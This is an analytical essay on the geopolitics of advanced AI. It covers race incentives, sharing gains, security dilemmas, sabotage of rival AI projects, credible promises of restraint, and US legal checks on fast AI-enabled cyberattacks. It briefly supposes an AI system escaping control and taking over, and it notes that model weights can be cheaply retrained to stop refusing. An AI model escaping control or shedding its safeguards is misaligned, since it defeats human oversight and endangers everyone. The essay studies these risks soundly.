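A developer that is ahead can use its lead to make its systems safer. Anthropic did this on a small scale in the spring of 2026, when it held Mythos-class models back from general release because it thought no company had strong enough safeguards. OpenAI, by contrast, promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control very advanced AI, but disbanded the team in 2024. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a report that OpenAI never kept the promise.

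The leader in AI development can pause to work on safety, but it will fall behind if the pause outlasts its lead. Suppose the leader has a 10% risk of losing control of its next system, and each month of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Six months of work would lower the risk to 5.3%, and a year would lower it to 2.8%. With a lead over China of about six months at most, the United States could not take the full year without falling behind, unless China slowed down too. If China had stolen the model, even six months would be too long. A pause can also come too early, since some safety research needs the more advanced systems that the pause would delay.

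Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show how much a state's reason to race depends on what it expects its rival to do. In the usual argument for racing, each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, and a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. They think a race is more dangerous than this and its prize less certain, so they lower the 4 to 3 and the 2 to 1. A state that expects its rival to hold back now gains nothing by racing, because it gets 3 either way. A state that expects its rival to race still gains by racing, because 1 is better than 0. The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes.

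### Sharing the gains

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) argues that if technology made everyone vastly richer, fighting over the proceeds would make little sense. Suppose two states have one unit of wealth each and value every tenfold increase equally. If AI multiplied their combined wealth by 1,000, an even split would give each state three tenfold increases, while taking everything would give the winner about 3.3. If the loser of a fight stayed at one unit, a state would have to be about 91% sure of winning to prefer fighting.

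The best objection to Drexler's bargain is that states also care about relative power. After an even split, each state would be 1,000 times richer but no safer from the other, and a government that mainly wanted to be stronger than its rival would still want everything. The bargain therefore depends on security as well as wealth. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), Drexler proposes that rivals deploy defensive systems together, in a way each can verify. He accepts that states may keep competing in the near term and cooperate only late, but by then the leader may have less need of a bargain.

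In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler would also allow a state to pressure a rival to accept such an arrangement. He thinks the pressure would be more credible if the arrangement clearly reduced the risks for both sides. But the stronger state would propose the terms, and its rival might not agree that they were good for both.

There has been little sharing of this kind so far. Rivals get the patches for common software, but the United States is trying to stop China from getting its best chips.

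### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when a state protects itself in a way that makes another state less safe. The other state then responds, and both may end up worse off. A missile shield can have this effect because it weakens a rival's retaliation, and so can a well-defended computer network.

In a hypothetical case, States A and B can each black out the other's power grid. A would gain 40 by attacking B but would lose 100 when B retaliated. A then uses AI to repair its own networks, which lowers that loss to 20.

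| Who has repaired their networks | A's gain from attacking | A's loss from retaliation | Net result for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 100 | −60 |
| Only A | 40 | 20 | +20 |
| Both | 8 | 20 | −12 |

A may only have wanted to protect its hospitals, but it has also made attacking B worthwhile for itself. B can see that its threat to retaliate has lost most of its force, and it doesn't know what A intends. It might look for new ways into A's networks, or attack before A finishes its repairs. If B repairs its own networks instead, both states end up safer than they were at the start, but the period when only A has finished is dangerous.

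A could shorten that period by giving B the same patches, and would lose very little by doing so. Missile defences are harder to share convincingly. In 1986 Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union, and Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him. Patches for A's secret military networks would be hard to share too, since they might show B how those networks work.

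In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, researchers associated with the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory worry that AI could find a way to stop the United States from retaliating. They suggest keeping many different means of attack ready so that some would always work, but acknowledge that this could start a destabilising arms race. A rival would see a growing number of weapons and would have to take America's word that they were only for retaliation. A comment on *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* paraphrases Drexler as arguing that better verification could help distinguish defensive preparations from offensive ones.

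### Four proposals for a world order

Drexler's bargain would leave rival states in place. The main proposals, including this one, differ in who would control the most capable systems.

| Proposal | Who controls the most capable systems | What outsiders or rivals get |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's coalition | Democracies and their companies | No advanced chips for adversaries; membership for states that meet its standards |
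| Bengio's laboratories | Several non-profit bodies in different countries | Treaties that they can verify |
| Drexler's bargain | Rival states | Greater wealth and verifiable defences |
| Forethought's interim project | A group of democratic governments | Large benefits and assurances about their sovereignty |

Amodei thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to share chips and chip-making equipment with each other, deny them to adversaries, and defend each other. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally all of them eventually would. But coalition partners could not be sure of keeping their access. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) points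 out that the June order against Fable and Mythos, which also covered users in allied democracies, came the day after he published the essay.

Ryan objects that a closed group cannot see what is happening in the countries it leaves out, though an engineered disease or an out-of-control AI system could just as easily come from there. Those countries would also have little reason to obey rules they had no part in writing. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, was meant for rivals as well as friends. Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI but thinks biological weapons may be an exception, since even dictatorships do not want a massive bioterrorist attack. A coalition could therefore negotiate with its rivals on biological weapons, though this would probably be harder if it was also trying to contain them, as he suggested in January.

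Bengio would spread power more widely, through non-profit laboratories that governments fund but keep at arm's length and that several countries govern together. He compares them to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Putting them in different countries would make it harder for any one government or company to use superintelligence for itself. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* proposes a single shared programme instead, partly because states may realise only afterwards that an AI system had become powerful enough to dominate the others.

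Every laboratory in Bengio's plan would be on some government's territory, which is the plan's weak point. That government could seize the laboratory, just as Amodei warns that governments could seize data centres that foreign companies had built in their countries. More sites would also give thieves more chances to steal a model. If the laboratories shared all their results, one theft could expose all of them, but if they kept secrets from each other, they might start to race.

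Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how a world government could arise without anyone planning it. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whom it should obey, and the obvious choice is the board in charge of the project. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, that board might be able to disarm every army and block every competitor. The board would then decide whether to hand power back to other governments.

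Forethought thinks this possibility makes it more desirable for several democracies to run the first project together, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. The arrangement would be temporary, and members would renegotiate it after a set number of years. They would have fixed votes so that none could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Forethought holds these views weakly and does not claim that such a project would be best overall.

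The division of votes affects how likely authoritarian governments are to control the project. Suppose it has five members, each with an independent 10% chance of becoming authoritarian. With equal votes, the chance that authoritarian governments hold a majority is about 0.9%. If one member holds more than half of the votes, the chance is 10%, the same as if that country ran the project alone. Forethought favours giving larger countries more votes, partly to make the plan acceptable to the United States. If most of the computers were in the United States, a vote against that country might be hard to enforce.

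Even a well-meaning project would hold a monopoly, and the deadline for renegotiation would bind it only if somebody could enforce it. By then, there might be nobody outside the project strong enough to do so. The members might also sincerely believe that giving up control was too dangerous. Bengio warns that people may justify using superintelligence to gain power by pointing to what their adversaries might do first. A board that had started with good intentions could make the same argument every time the deadline came up.

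### Stopping others from building dangerous AI

A leader would also have to decide whether to let anyone else build systems like its own. One reason to stop them is that the risk grows with the number of projects. If each project has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, ten independent projects have an 18% chance of causing at least one. Defences against an engineered disease may also arrive too late, and the leader may have only a short time to prevent others from catching up.

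This calculation leaves out the danger of stopping other projects. Stopping nine of the ten removes about 16 percentage points of risk, so it does more harm than good if it creates more than a 16% chance of an equally bad war. If there is only one rival project, stopping it removes only about two points. The case for stopping projects is therefore strongest when there are many small developers, who could not fight back but might be hard to find, and much weaker when there is a single nuclear-armed rival.

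Forethought lists sabotage, persuasion and force as ways the first project to build superintelligence might block others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine a version in which states threaten to sabotage any project that aims at superintelligence. They think this could give safety research more time but could not stop progress permanently, because better chips and methods would eventually make large data centres unnecessary. AI could also help a project repair its software until cyber sabotage no longer worked. States that still wanted to stop the project would then have to threaten missile strikes, and might strike a data centre because of faulty intelligence.

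The leader might describe all this as protection, but a rival has little reason to see it that way if the leader continues its own programme. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions behind an AI race: superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, and states put their survival first. They argue that a race would therefore increase the risk of war between great powers. A campaign to stop other programmes could also start the war it was meant to prevent, because a state that thinks its survival depends on its programme may fight to keep it.

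Coercion would be easier to defend if the leader accepted the same limits and inspections it demanded of everyone else. But the leader would then have to give up its monopoly, which some supporters of prevention might see as the main protection.

### Telling defence from offence

When governments use the same technology, the clearest difference is often what they do with the result. Suppose two governments use the same model to find a flaw in a widely used internet router. One keeps the flaw secret. The other reports it to the manufacturer, which publishes a patch, and over the next few months the flaw becomes useless for attacks. The government that reported it has given up a weapon, and its rivals can confirm this by examining the patch, though they can't tell how many other flaws it has kept secret.

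Few defensive uses leave good evidence that they are defensive. Software that counts missile trucks to verify a treaty could send their locations to a targeting team the same day, with no change visible from outside. Transparency helps if the other side can see where the images go and who receives the results, but the benefit may not last if the owner can expel the inspectors and keep using the software.

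Rivals therefore also need to know who could stop the system if its owner changed its purpose. If a treaty body ran the counting software on its own computers and each state supplied images of its own bases, any state could cut off its images when it suspected misuse. That state would lose the monitoring, but it could move its launchers before the old locations were of much use. In Forethought's project, a member that could only vote would have much less protection than one that could shut down part of the computing power.

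## Rivals' fear of use and how a state could promise restraint

A rival may attack a state because of what it expects that state to do with AI, even if the state has no such plans. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) call the worst of these expected uses "trampling", or using an AI-based advantage to end another state's existence as an independent power. They ask whether the United States could convincingly promise restraint, meaning that it would not threaten other states' survival even if it could.

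Private companies own the leading American models, but this may not reassure rival states. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became better than any human at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to a study that Patell and Guest quote.

### Why a stronger state's promise is hard to believe

States sometimes fight because they misjudge each other. They can also fight because of a commitment problem, even when both sides know everything about each other. The political scientist Robert Powell analysed this cause of war in 2006. A state that is about to become much stronger cannot guarantee how it will act later, so its rival has to consider what it will want to do once it is strong.

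Suppose States A and B share a territory that yields 10 a year for ten years. B has an even chance of winning all of it in a war this year, and each side would lose 20 in the fighting, so war is worth 30 to B. From next year, A will be so strong that it could take the whole territory with almost no losses. A would willingly promise B half of the yield for all ten years, which would be worth 50 to each of them. But B knows that A will have no reason to keep this promise next year. The most A can hand over before then is this year's 10, so B fights, and both end up worse off than if A could have committed itself to the promise. B was right about what A would do, so better intelligence or more candid diplomacy would not have prevented the war.

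### When a rival would attack

If B attacks, it pays the cost of war, c. If it waits, there is a chance p that A will trample it, which would cost it L. B therefore attacks if

p × L > c

Suppose being trampled by A would be a loss of 100 for B, and war would be a loss of 30. B then attacks if it thinks the chance of trampling is above 30%. If B thinks A has a 40% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage and a 50% chance of then using it to trample B, the chance of trampling is 20%, and B does not attack. If B instead thinks hostile use is 90% likely, the chance of trampling is 36%, and B attacks. A's technology is the same in both cases, and its real intentions might be too, since only B's estimate of them has changed.

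How B expects A to use the advantage does not always affect whether B attacks. If B thought A had only a 25% chance of gaining the advantage, B would not attack even if it was certain that A would abuse it.

B might also doubt that an attack would work. If an attack has only a 50% chance of stopping A's programme, the threshold doubles to 60%, and B would not attack in either of the cases above. If B would lose only 5 by using sabotage instead, and sabotage also works half the time, B would try it whenever the chance of trampling is above 10%. But if there is a 20% chance that the sabotage leads to war, B's expected loss from it is 11 and the threshold rises to 22%. So a rival's decision may depend on how it expects the leader to respond to a small attack.

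*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out a framework for such decisions. The newsletter Import AI quotes its four variables: the expected shift in power, how well preventive strategies would work, what the state would lose by using them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Each has a counterpart in the rule above. The last corresponds to the chance of hostile use, and is the one a promise of restraint could change.

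### How likely preventive action is

Hendrycks and colleagues think states will very likely sabotage any rival project that seems about to produce a strategic monopoly, and that fear of sabotage will stop states from seeking one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutually assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

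A state could start with espionage and then covertly damage a rival's training run, the long computation that produces a model. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so the rival might not notice. If this failed, the state could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. No state can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

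They do not think this standoff will stay stable on its own. They want states to agree on how sabotage escalates, build data centres far from cities, promise not to fortify those centres, and allow inspections so that no state bombs a centre that only runs consumer services such as a shopping assistant. AI systems might carry out some of these inspections and report only whether a site complies, without revealing its secrets.

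Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence), breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the earlier ones are true:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- China then takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
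- The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

Together, these estimates give about a 25% chance that MAIM works as Hendrycks and colleagues expect. Raising each estimate by ten percentage points would give 39%, and lowering each by ten would give 15%. The estimates also imply a 17% chance that China acts and the United States does not back down, which may be the most dangerous outcome. But most of the actions China could take are short of war, and Delaney thinks the more violent ones are much less likely.

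Delaney's main doubts are about when China would act. AI research has no single moment comparable to a missile launch, so the United States could expand its data centres gradually without ever giving China an obvious reason to attack. China might also expect to catch up by stealing or copying models. But Delaney argues that an unclear line can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would make NATO shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is probably more careful because NATO might.

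Katzke and Futerman think a state could race without much risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or still thought they could win. They think a project of the necessary scale probably could not be kept secret. A rival would have to strike before the system was finished, and might choose a limited attack in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei has written about using AI for "robust military superiority", which could give China and Russia good reason to worry.

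Katzke and Futerman adopt the assumptions behind the race only for the sake of argument, to show that people who accept them should fear the race. They therefore don't estimate how likely a war is, and their argument is much weaker if nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence.

Researchers at RAND are much less worried. In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), Zachary Burdette and three colleagues consider preventive war and other paths to conflict, such as leaders starting a war to distract from unemployment or following hawkish advice from software. According to RAND's summary, they find these paths unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit the risk. The argument is weakest where it relies on nuclear deterrence,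 since a rival would consider preventive war mainly because it feared that AI was about to end that deterrence.

The historical record partly supports Burdette and his colleagues. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not, even though China had no bomb yet. States have been more willing to use sabotage, such as the Stuxnet program that damaged Iranian centrifuges. A deliberate war to stop a nuclear power's AI programme therefore looks unlikely while the leader is only months ahead, but covert sabotage seems more plausible. No state has faced this decision over a technology that might end nuclear deterrence, so the record is a weak guide to that case.

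### A game of promises

Patell and Guest use a game to find out which promises a frightened rival could believe. They reverse a game by James Fearon in which a state tries to prove that it would fight, so that State A wants to prove that it would hold back.

A is either restrained or aggressive. A restrained A gains nothing by trampling B, and an aggressive A gains G. A knows which it is, but B knows only the odds. The game has three stages:

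1. A chooses a signal, which carries a cost m. It can also choose to send none.
2. B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If it attacks, the game ends.
3. If B has not attacked, A gains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to trample B.

B loses c if it attacks, a larger amount L if A tramples it, and nothing if A holds back. A's payoff depends on the kind of signal it has sent. G is zero if A is restrained.

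| Kind of signal | When A pays m | B attacks | A tramples B | A holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | −c | G − m | 0 |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever happens | −c − m | G − m | −m |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever A then does | −c | G − m | −m |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it gets m back if it keeps its promise | −c − m | G − m | 0 |

A public promise restrains an aggressive A only if breaking it would damage A's reputation by at least G, the amount A would gain from dominating B. Suppose G is 50. If the damage is 20, an aggressive A makes the promise, waits until it has the advantage, and dominates B for a net gain of 30. If the damage is 60, dominating B would leave A 10 worse off, so it holds back. Both kinds of state make the same promise, so B still does not learn which kind A is. When the damage is large enough, B does not need to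 know, because even an aggressive A would keep the promise.

A cost that A pays in advance does not help B tell whether A is restrained or aggressive. If war would cost A 30, a restrained A would pay up to 30 to avoid it. An aggressive A would pay up to 80, because it would avoid the war and also get to trample B. Any cost high enough to deter an aggressive A would also deter a restrained one. Paying doesn't change A's later incentives either, since the money is gone whether or not A tramples B. Costs that A pays in instalments fail for similar reasons.

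In one special case, a signal does distinguish an aggressive A from a restrained one. An aggressive A might fear holding back, perhaps because B could build its own superintelligence later. Suppose it expects to lose 40 by holding back, more than the 30 it would lose in a war now. If the penalty for breaking a promise is at least 80, an aggressive A would lose at least 30 by promising and then trampling, and 40 by promising and keeping its word. Since it gains nothing by pretending to be restrained, only a restrained A makes the promise, and B can believe it. A deposit that A recovers by keeping its word can work in the same way.

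Even then, the signal does not guarantee peace. If A makes no promise, B attacks because it concludes that A is aggressive. The case also requires a government that would rather fight a major war immediately than live with a rival that might catch up.

The real problem may be easier than the one in the game, where A is certain to gain the advantage unless B attacks, and an attack always stops A from gaining it.

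### How power and time weaken a promise

Patell and Guest identify two reasons why a promise that looks solid today may not last. The first, the power-shift problem, is that gaining the advantage could make the penalty for breaking a promise trivial. Losing a $1 trillion deposit would hurt the United States now, but much less if AI made its economy a hundred times larger. A reputation for keeping promises might also matter less. Other states can punish a government that breaks its word because it will need their trade or support again, but a state with a decisive advantage might not need either. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if they benefited.

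The gain from domination might also be smaller than the rival fears. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that would let the United States prevail over China from one that would let it do so with almost no harm to itself. With only the first, a confrontation could still put American cities at risk and divert resources from a booming economy. The United States might prefer to outgrow its rivals and protect its reputation. Patell and Guest think this preference would help somewhat, but probably not enough to make a promise of restraint believable on its own.

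The second reason, the type-shift problem, is that governments change. An election may bring in a more aggressive leader, or the same leader may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a restrained American government turns aggressive. The chance that it has done so is 27% after three years and 34% after four. A rival that would attack if this chance exceeded 30% would therefore accept the promise if it expected the advantage within three years, but not if it expected the advantage to take four. A large enough penalty would also stop an aggressive successor, but nobody knows today how large it would have to be, because that depends on how much a future leader will value domination.

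### Ways to bind a future government

Diplomacy and appointments are the easiest measures to start with. American officials could repeatedly explain what they want AI for, and the president could give military posts to people with a record of caring about other states' sovereignty. But private assurances are easy to give, so an aggressive government would give them too. A cautious general may also retire before the advantage arrives. Regular talks would at least help American officials find out whether their promises are reassuring a rival before it decides to attack. Congress could make breaking a promise more politically damaging at home by tightening its control over the use of force.

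To make a stronger promise, a state would try to make trampling difficult or impossible. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The United States could write respect for sovereignty into its models' specifications, the documents in which developers set out how a system should behave. American models would then refuse to help anyone overthrow a foreign government. They would also have to refuse to help build successors without the same rule, or the promise would last only one generation of models.

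Developers cannot yet make models follow such rules reliably. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also cheaply train it to stop refusing, so a rival would have to check that the government had not changed its copy. The rival would also need to know that no secret data centre was running a different model, which might mean tracking much of the computing power in the country. Even a model that followed the rules could do a great deal of harmless-looking research that others turned into weapons, and it would be far less useful if it refused all such research. A method for making a rule permanent could also lock in a bad rule, and would make it harder to correct a system that turned out to be dangerous.

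Special hardware could instead prevent chips from running systems with particularly threatening abilities. Its designers think the technology may need several more years of development. It also would not solve the problem that some useful research also helps the military.

Chips could also serve as a deposit. The United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them. With a deposit of money, the United States could wait until it got the money back and attack the next day. Chips avoid this problem because they could stay abroad indefinitely and still be useful.

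The deposit of chips would have to be very large. A government that expected to dominate the world might willingly lose a tenth of America's chips. But keeping most of them abroad would give the host country enormous influence over the United States, and Congress would be unlikely to agree to that. The United States might also use its AI to take the chips back by force. The host could make this harder by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival, but the rival would have to believe that the host would do so. An American ally might hesitate to destroy them, and the United States would not trust a friend of China with its chips.

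A third idea is to build weapons that cannot strike first. Patell and Guest borrow Eric Drexler's idea of an "active shield", which would fire only after detecting an attack. Nuclear weapons already have locks that stop a soldier from using them without authorisation, so locking a weapon is possible in principle. But those locks don't restrain the government that owns the weapon.

Such shields would reassure a rival only if they made up a large part of the arsenal, since the United States could otherwise attack with the rest. The rival would also have to be sure that nobody could remove the locks or secretly build ordinary weapons. The hardest part is giving the weapon reliable evidence of whether an attack has happened. A government that wanted to strike first could feed it false data about an attack, and a rival could try to hide a real one. Each side might also propose tests that it secretly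 knew how to fool. A lock that only checks the weapon's location is simpler. It could, for example, disable a missile that entered a rival's airspace, but this would also stop the owner from retaliating with it.

An automatic penalty would take effect if the United States struck first. For example, a switch might cut power to important military data centres as soon as sensors detected an American attack. The closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Any party could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. But no computer controlled that process, and sanctions do not disable a country's armed forces.

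A rival could try to trigger the penalty with forged evidence and then attack while the data centres were down. Even without forgery, a system with a 1% chance of a false alarm each year has an 18% chance of at least one over 20 years. The United States would want a way to cancel the penalty, but an aggressive US government could also use it to escape the penalty. Such a government could also build new data centres without the switch. Patell and Guest suggest that the penalty might also apply if the government were caught building them, but this again depends on the rival being able to find out.

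They consider the last three ideas (chips held abroad, shields and automatic penalties) speculative, and think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to such limits today. Preparing some of the measures could also do harm. If the Pentagon suddenly announced rules for weapons invented by AI, rivals might conclude that it was close to having such weapons.

### Why partial reassurance may be enough

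A real rival would not be certain that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to trample anybody. Each doubt makes an attack less attractive, so the promise does not have to remove the whole fear. With the same threshold of 30% as before, the rival would tolerate the following chances of hostile use:

| Chance that the leader gains a decisive advantage | Highest chance of hostile use the rival would tolerate |
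|---|---|
| 30% | 100% |
| 40% | 75% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 100% | 30% |

If a state has a 40% chance of gaining an advantage and its rival puts the chance of hostile use at 90%, two modest measures that each cut the chance of hostile use by a tenth would lower it to 73%, just enough to prevent an attack. If the advantage were certain, the same measures would not be nearly enough, and the state's promise would have to convince the rival that hostile use was unlikely. A state can therefore make a sufficient promise most easily while nobody is sure what AI will be able to do. The promise also need not last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

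This result depends heavily on how the rival's leaders compare being trampled with fighting a war. They might consider being trampled far worse, since they could lose their own power or lives as well as their country. If they considered it ten times as bad as war, the threshold would fall to 10%. With a 40% chance of an advantage, they would then tolerate at most a 25% chance of hostile use, and two modest measures would not be nearly enough.

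Some Americans may object that reassuring an adversary is a concession. Patell and Guest answer that the United States would benefit by avoiding a very destructive war, and that during the Cold War it sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to promote stability rather than to maximize its chance of victory. They acknowledge that once a state can make believable promises, rivals may use threats to extract promises from it about much more than sovereignty.

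### Restraint, balance or no superintelligence

A promise of restraint addresses only part of what a rival fears. Delaney points out that if an American superintelligence escaped control and took over, China would be no better off than under American domination. Suppose there is a 15% chance of this, and in the remaining cases the chance of trampling is 20%, as in the first example above. The total danger to the rival is then 32%, enough to justify an attack at the 30% threshold. A perfect promise of restraint would lower the danger only to 15%. A leader that wanted to reassure its rivals would therefore also need to show that its systems were under control.

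Preserving a balance of AI capability would make a decisive advantage less likely. The United States and China might advance slowly together, with each able to sabotage the other if it tried to pull ahead. Each would then have less need to trust the other's intentions. But a balance requires at least two advanced projects. If each had an independent 15% chance of escaping control, there would be a 28% chance that at least one did. Slower development might lower these risks, though only if the threat of sabotage slowed both sides and did not lead to war.

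The balance that Hendrycks and colleagues propose also depends on data centres being vulnerable. Delaney notes that someone who favours it might not want them to have the very best cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to see what is happening inside and disrupt it. Thieves could use the same weaknesses to steal a model. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Michael Mazarr rejects a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other over AI, and instead proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

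If everyone complied, not building superintelligence at all would remove both the decisive advantage and the risk of losing control of it. Katzke and Futerman think states could agree to this because they face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers that nobody races and would race only if it expected the other to. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, racing together at 1, and holding back alone at 0. It should hold back if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will, and inspections could provide that confidence.

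RAND describes a study that finds the race could instead be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Confidence in the rival would then not be enough by itself to stop a state from racing. The disagreement is largely about whether a government would rather be the only one with superintelligence or have nobody build it. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to be safe, and argue that even the winner might lose control of its system or lose its democracy. A government that wanted to dominate, or thought these dangers were small, would prefer to race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that shared dangers such as misuse and misaligned systems could create conditions for states to cooperate against the spread of the technology.

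Hendrycks and colleagues do not think a voluntary halt would work, because armed forces want the dangerous abilities it would forbid and, without inspections, each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy. That is doubtful at present, since the companies that build the most advanced models also sell them to ordinary customers. Inspectors might find the data centre but still have trouble telling whether it was being used for a forbidden project or a commercial product.

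A state can also prepare in case none of this works. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whoever leads the race. A state that could survive a rival's lead in this way would have less reason to attack early, and it could prepare without trusting anyone's promises. But some of these measures might look like preparations for an attack.

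A leading state can begin restraint alone, whereas a balance or a ban needs the rival's cooperation. But restraint is weakest when the leader is almost certain to gain a decisive advantage, which is when the rival has most to fear. A ban would reduce the danger more, but only if states could detect cheating. Delaney recommends research on verification whether or not one favours MAIM, and most of Patell and Guest's stronger measures depend on it. Governments would have to agree on inspections early, because a state that already had a decisive advantage might see no reason to let inspectors in.

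## Who inside a government decides, and what limits them

The first section compared States A and B as if each government were a single decision-maker. In a real government, a leader gives an order, others prepare and carry it out, and a few more could stop it if they learned of it in time.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | The president commands the armed forces and often attacks without asking Congress first | Xi Jinping leads the Communist Party and chairs the commission that commands the armed forces |
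| Military | Officers must refuse clearly illegal orders | Officers swear loyalty to the Party, and political commissars share command |
| Intelligence services | Need the president's written approval for covert action | Answer to the Party leadership |
| Legislature | Controls the money, and a few members get secret briefings | Can formally declare war but does not defy the leadership |
| Courts | Can overrule the executive but rarely rule on military operations | Work under the Party's leadership |
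| AI companies | Can refuse a contract and sue | Must by law assist intelligence work |

Xi has the final say in China's Central Military Commission, and therefore on major decisions about military AI. By the end of January 2026, the Party had expelled or begun investigating five of the commission's seven members who took office in 2022. This gives generals good reason not to tell Xi that a new system is unreliable. The thousands of purchasing requests that Probasco and colleagues examined suggest that officials far below Xi still influence what the armed forces buy.

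Chinese military writers have long complained of the "five incapables", meaning that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their orders, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. That gives Xi a reason to want AI that advises commanders or replaces some of their judgement. But he might also distrust a system run by generals he does not trust, so reckless use is not certain. Because China lacks legal checks, the outcome depends heavily on Xi and on what people dare to tell him.

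### American legal checks

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents of both parties have ordered limited attacks without a vote. Congress tried to regain some control in 1973 with the War Powers Resolution. It requires a president who sends the armed forces into "hostilities" to report to Congress within 48 hours and to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. The president can take up to 30 more days if a safe withdrawal requires it.

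Much depends on what counts as hostilities. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not, partly because American forces faced little danger. In 2025 the Trump administration made a similar argument about its strikes, largely by drone, on boats it accused of smuggling drugs. An attack by software would put even fewer Americans in danger. If a president went ahead without Congress's approval, Congress would probably need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto and stop him.

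Covert action, in which the United States hides its role, has stricter rules. The president must approve it in writing and normally tell the intelligence committees of Congress before it starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can tell only eight senior members, or delay the notice and explain why later. The members who are told cannot veto the action. The rules exempt traditional military activities, and a 2018 law put most secret military operations in cyberspace into that category. The Pentagon must instead notify the defence committees within 48 hours after a sensitive cyber operation.

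Congress may not know that a capability exists. The Pentagon keeps its most secret projects in special access programmes. For the most sensitive of these, called waived programmes, it can report only to the chairs and senior minority members of the defence committees. Those members cannot discuss what they hear with most of their colleagues, or with an outside engineer who might spot a flaw. Patell and Guest include special access programmes and war powers among the institutions the United States could change to make a promise of restraint easier to believe.

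The Pentagon also has a directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It says commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review some weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. The directive is policy, not law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

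### An attack that is over in 40 minutes

Suppose the president approves an AI system that breaks into a rival's air-defence network and shuts it down within 40 minutes.

| Check | Does it apply? | When does Congress learn of the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| War Powers Resolution | Doubtful, since no American may be in danger | Up to 48 hours after the start, if the president accepts that it applies |
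| Covert action rules | Yes if an intelligence agency does it in secret, mostly not if the military does | Usually before, but perhaps only eight members |
| Notice of military cyber operations | Probably, if the military does it | Up to 48 hours after the end |
| Special access rules | To the programme, not to the attack | They give no notice of the attack, though a few members may know the tool exists |
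| Autonomous weapons directive | No, it exempts cyber capabilities | It gives no notice |

If the military carried out the attack, Congress might not hear of it until two days later, after the rival had decided how to respond. The 60-day limit would be irrelevant. Courts have usually refused to hear challenges to military operations, and none could hear one in 40 minutes. The law of war would still apply, but the Pentagon's own lawyers would be applying it.

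The only people who could stop such an attack beforehand would therefore work for the president: the defence secretary, the commander of the military's cyber forces, their lawyers and the operators. The president can dismiss the senior ones, and AI could replace some of the others. A swarm of armed drones would face somewhat more scrutiny, because the directive on autonomous weapons would apply to it. Congress could restrict software attacks in advance with rules based on the damage they do instead of the danger to American troops, but it has not.

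### What the president's advisers might recommend

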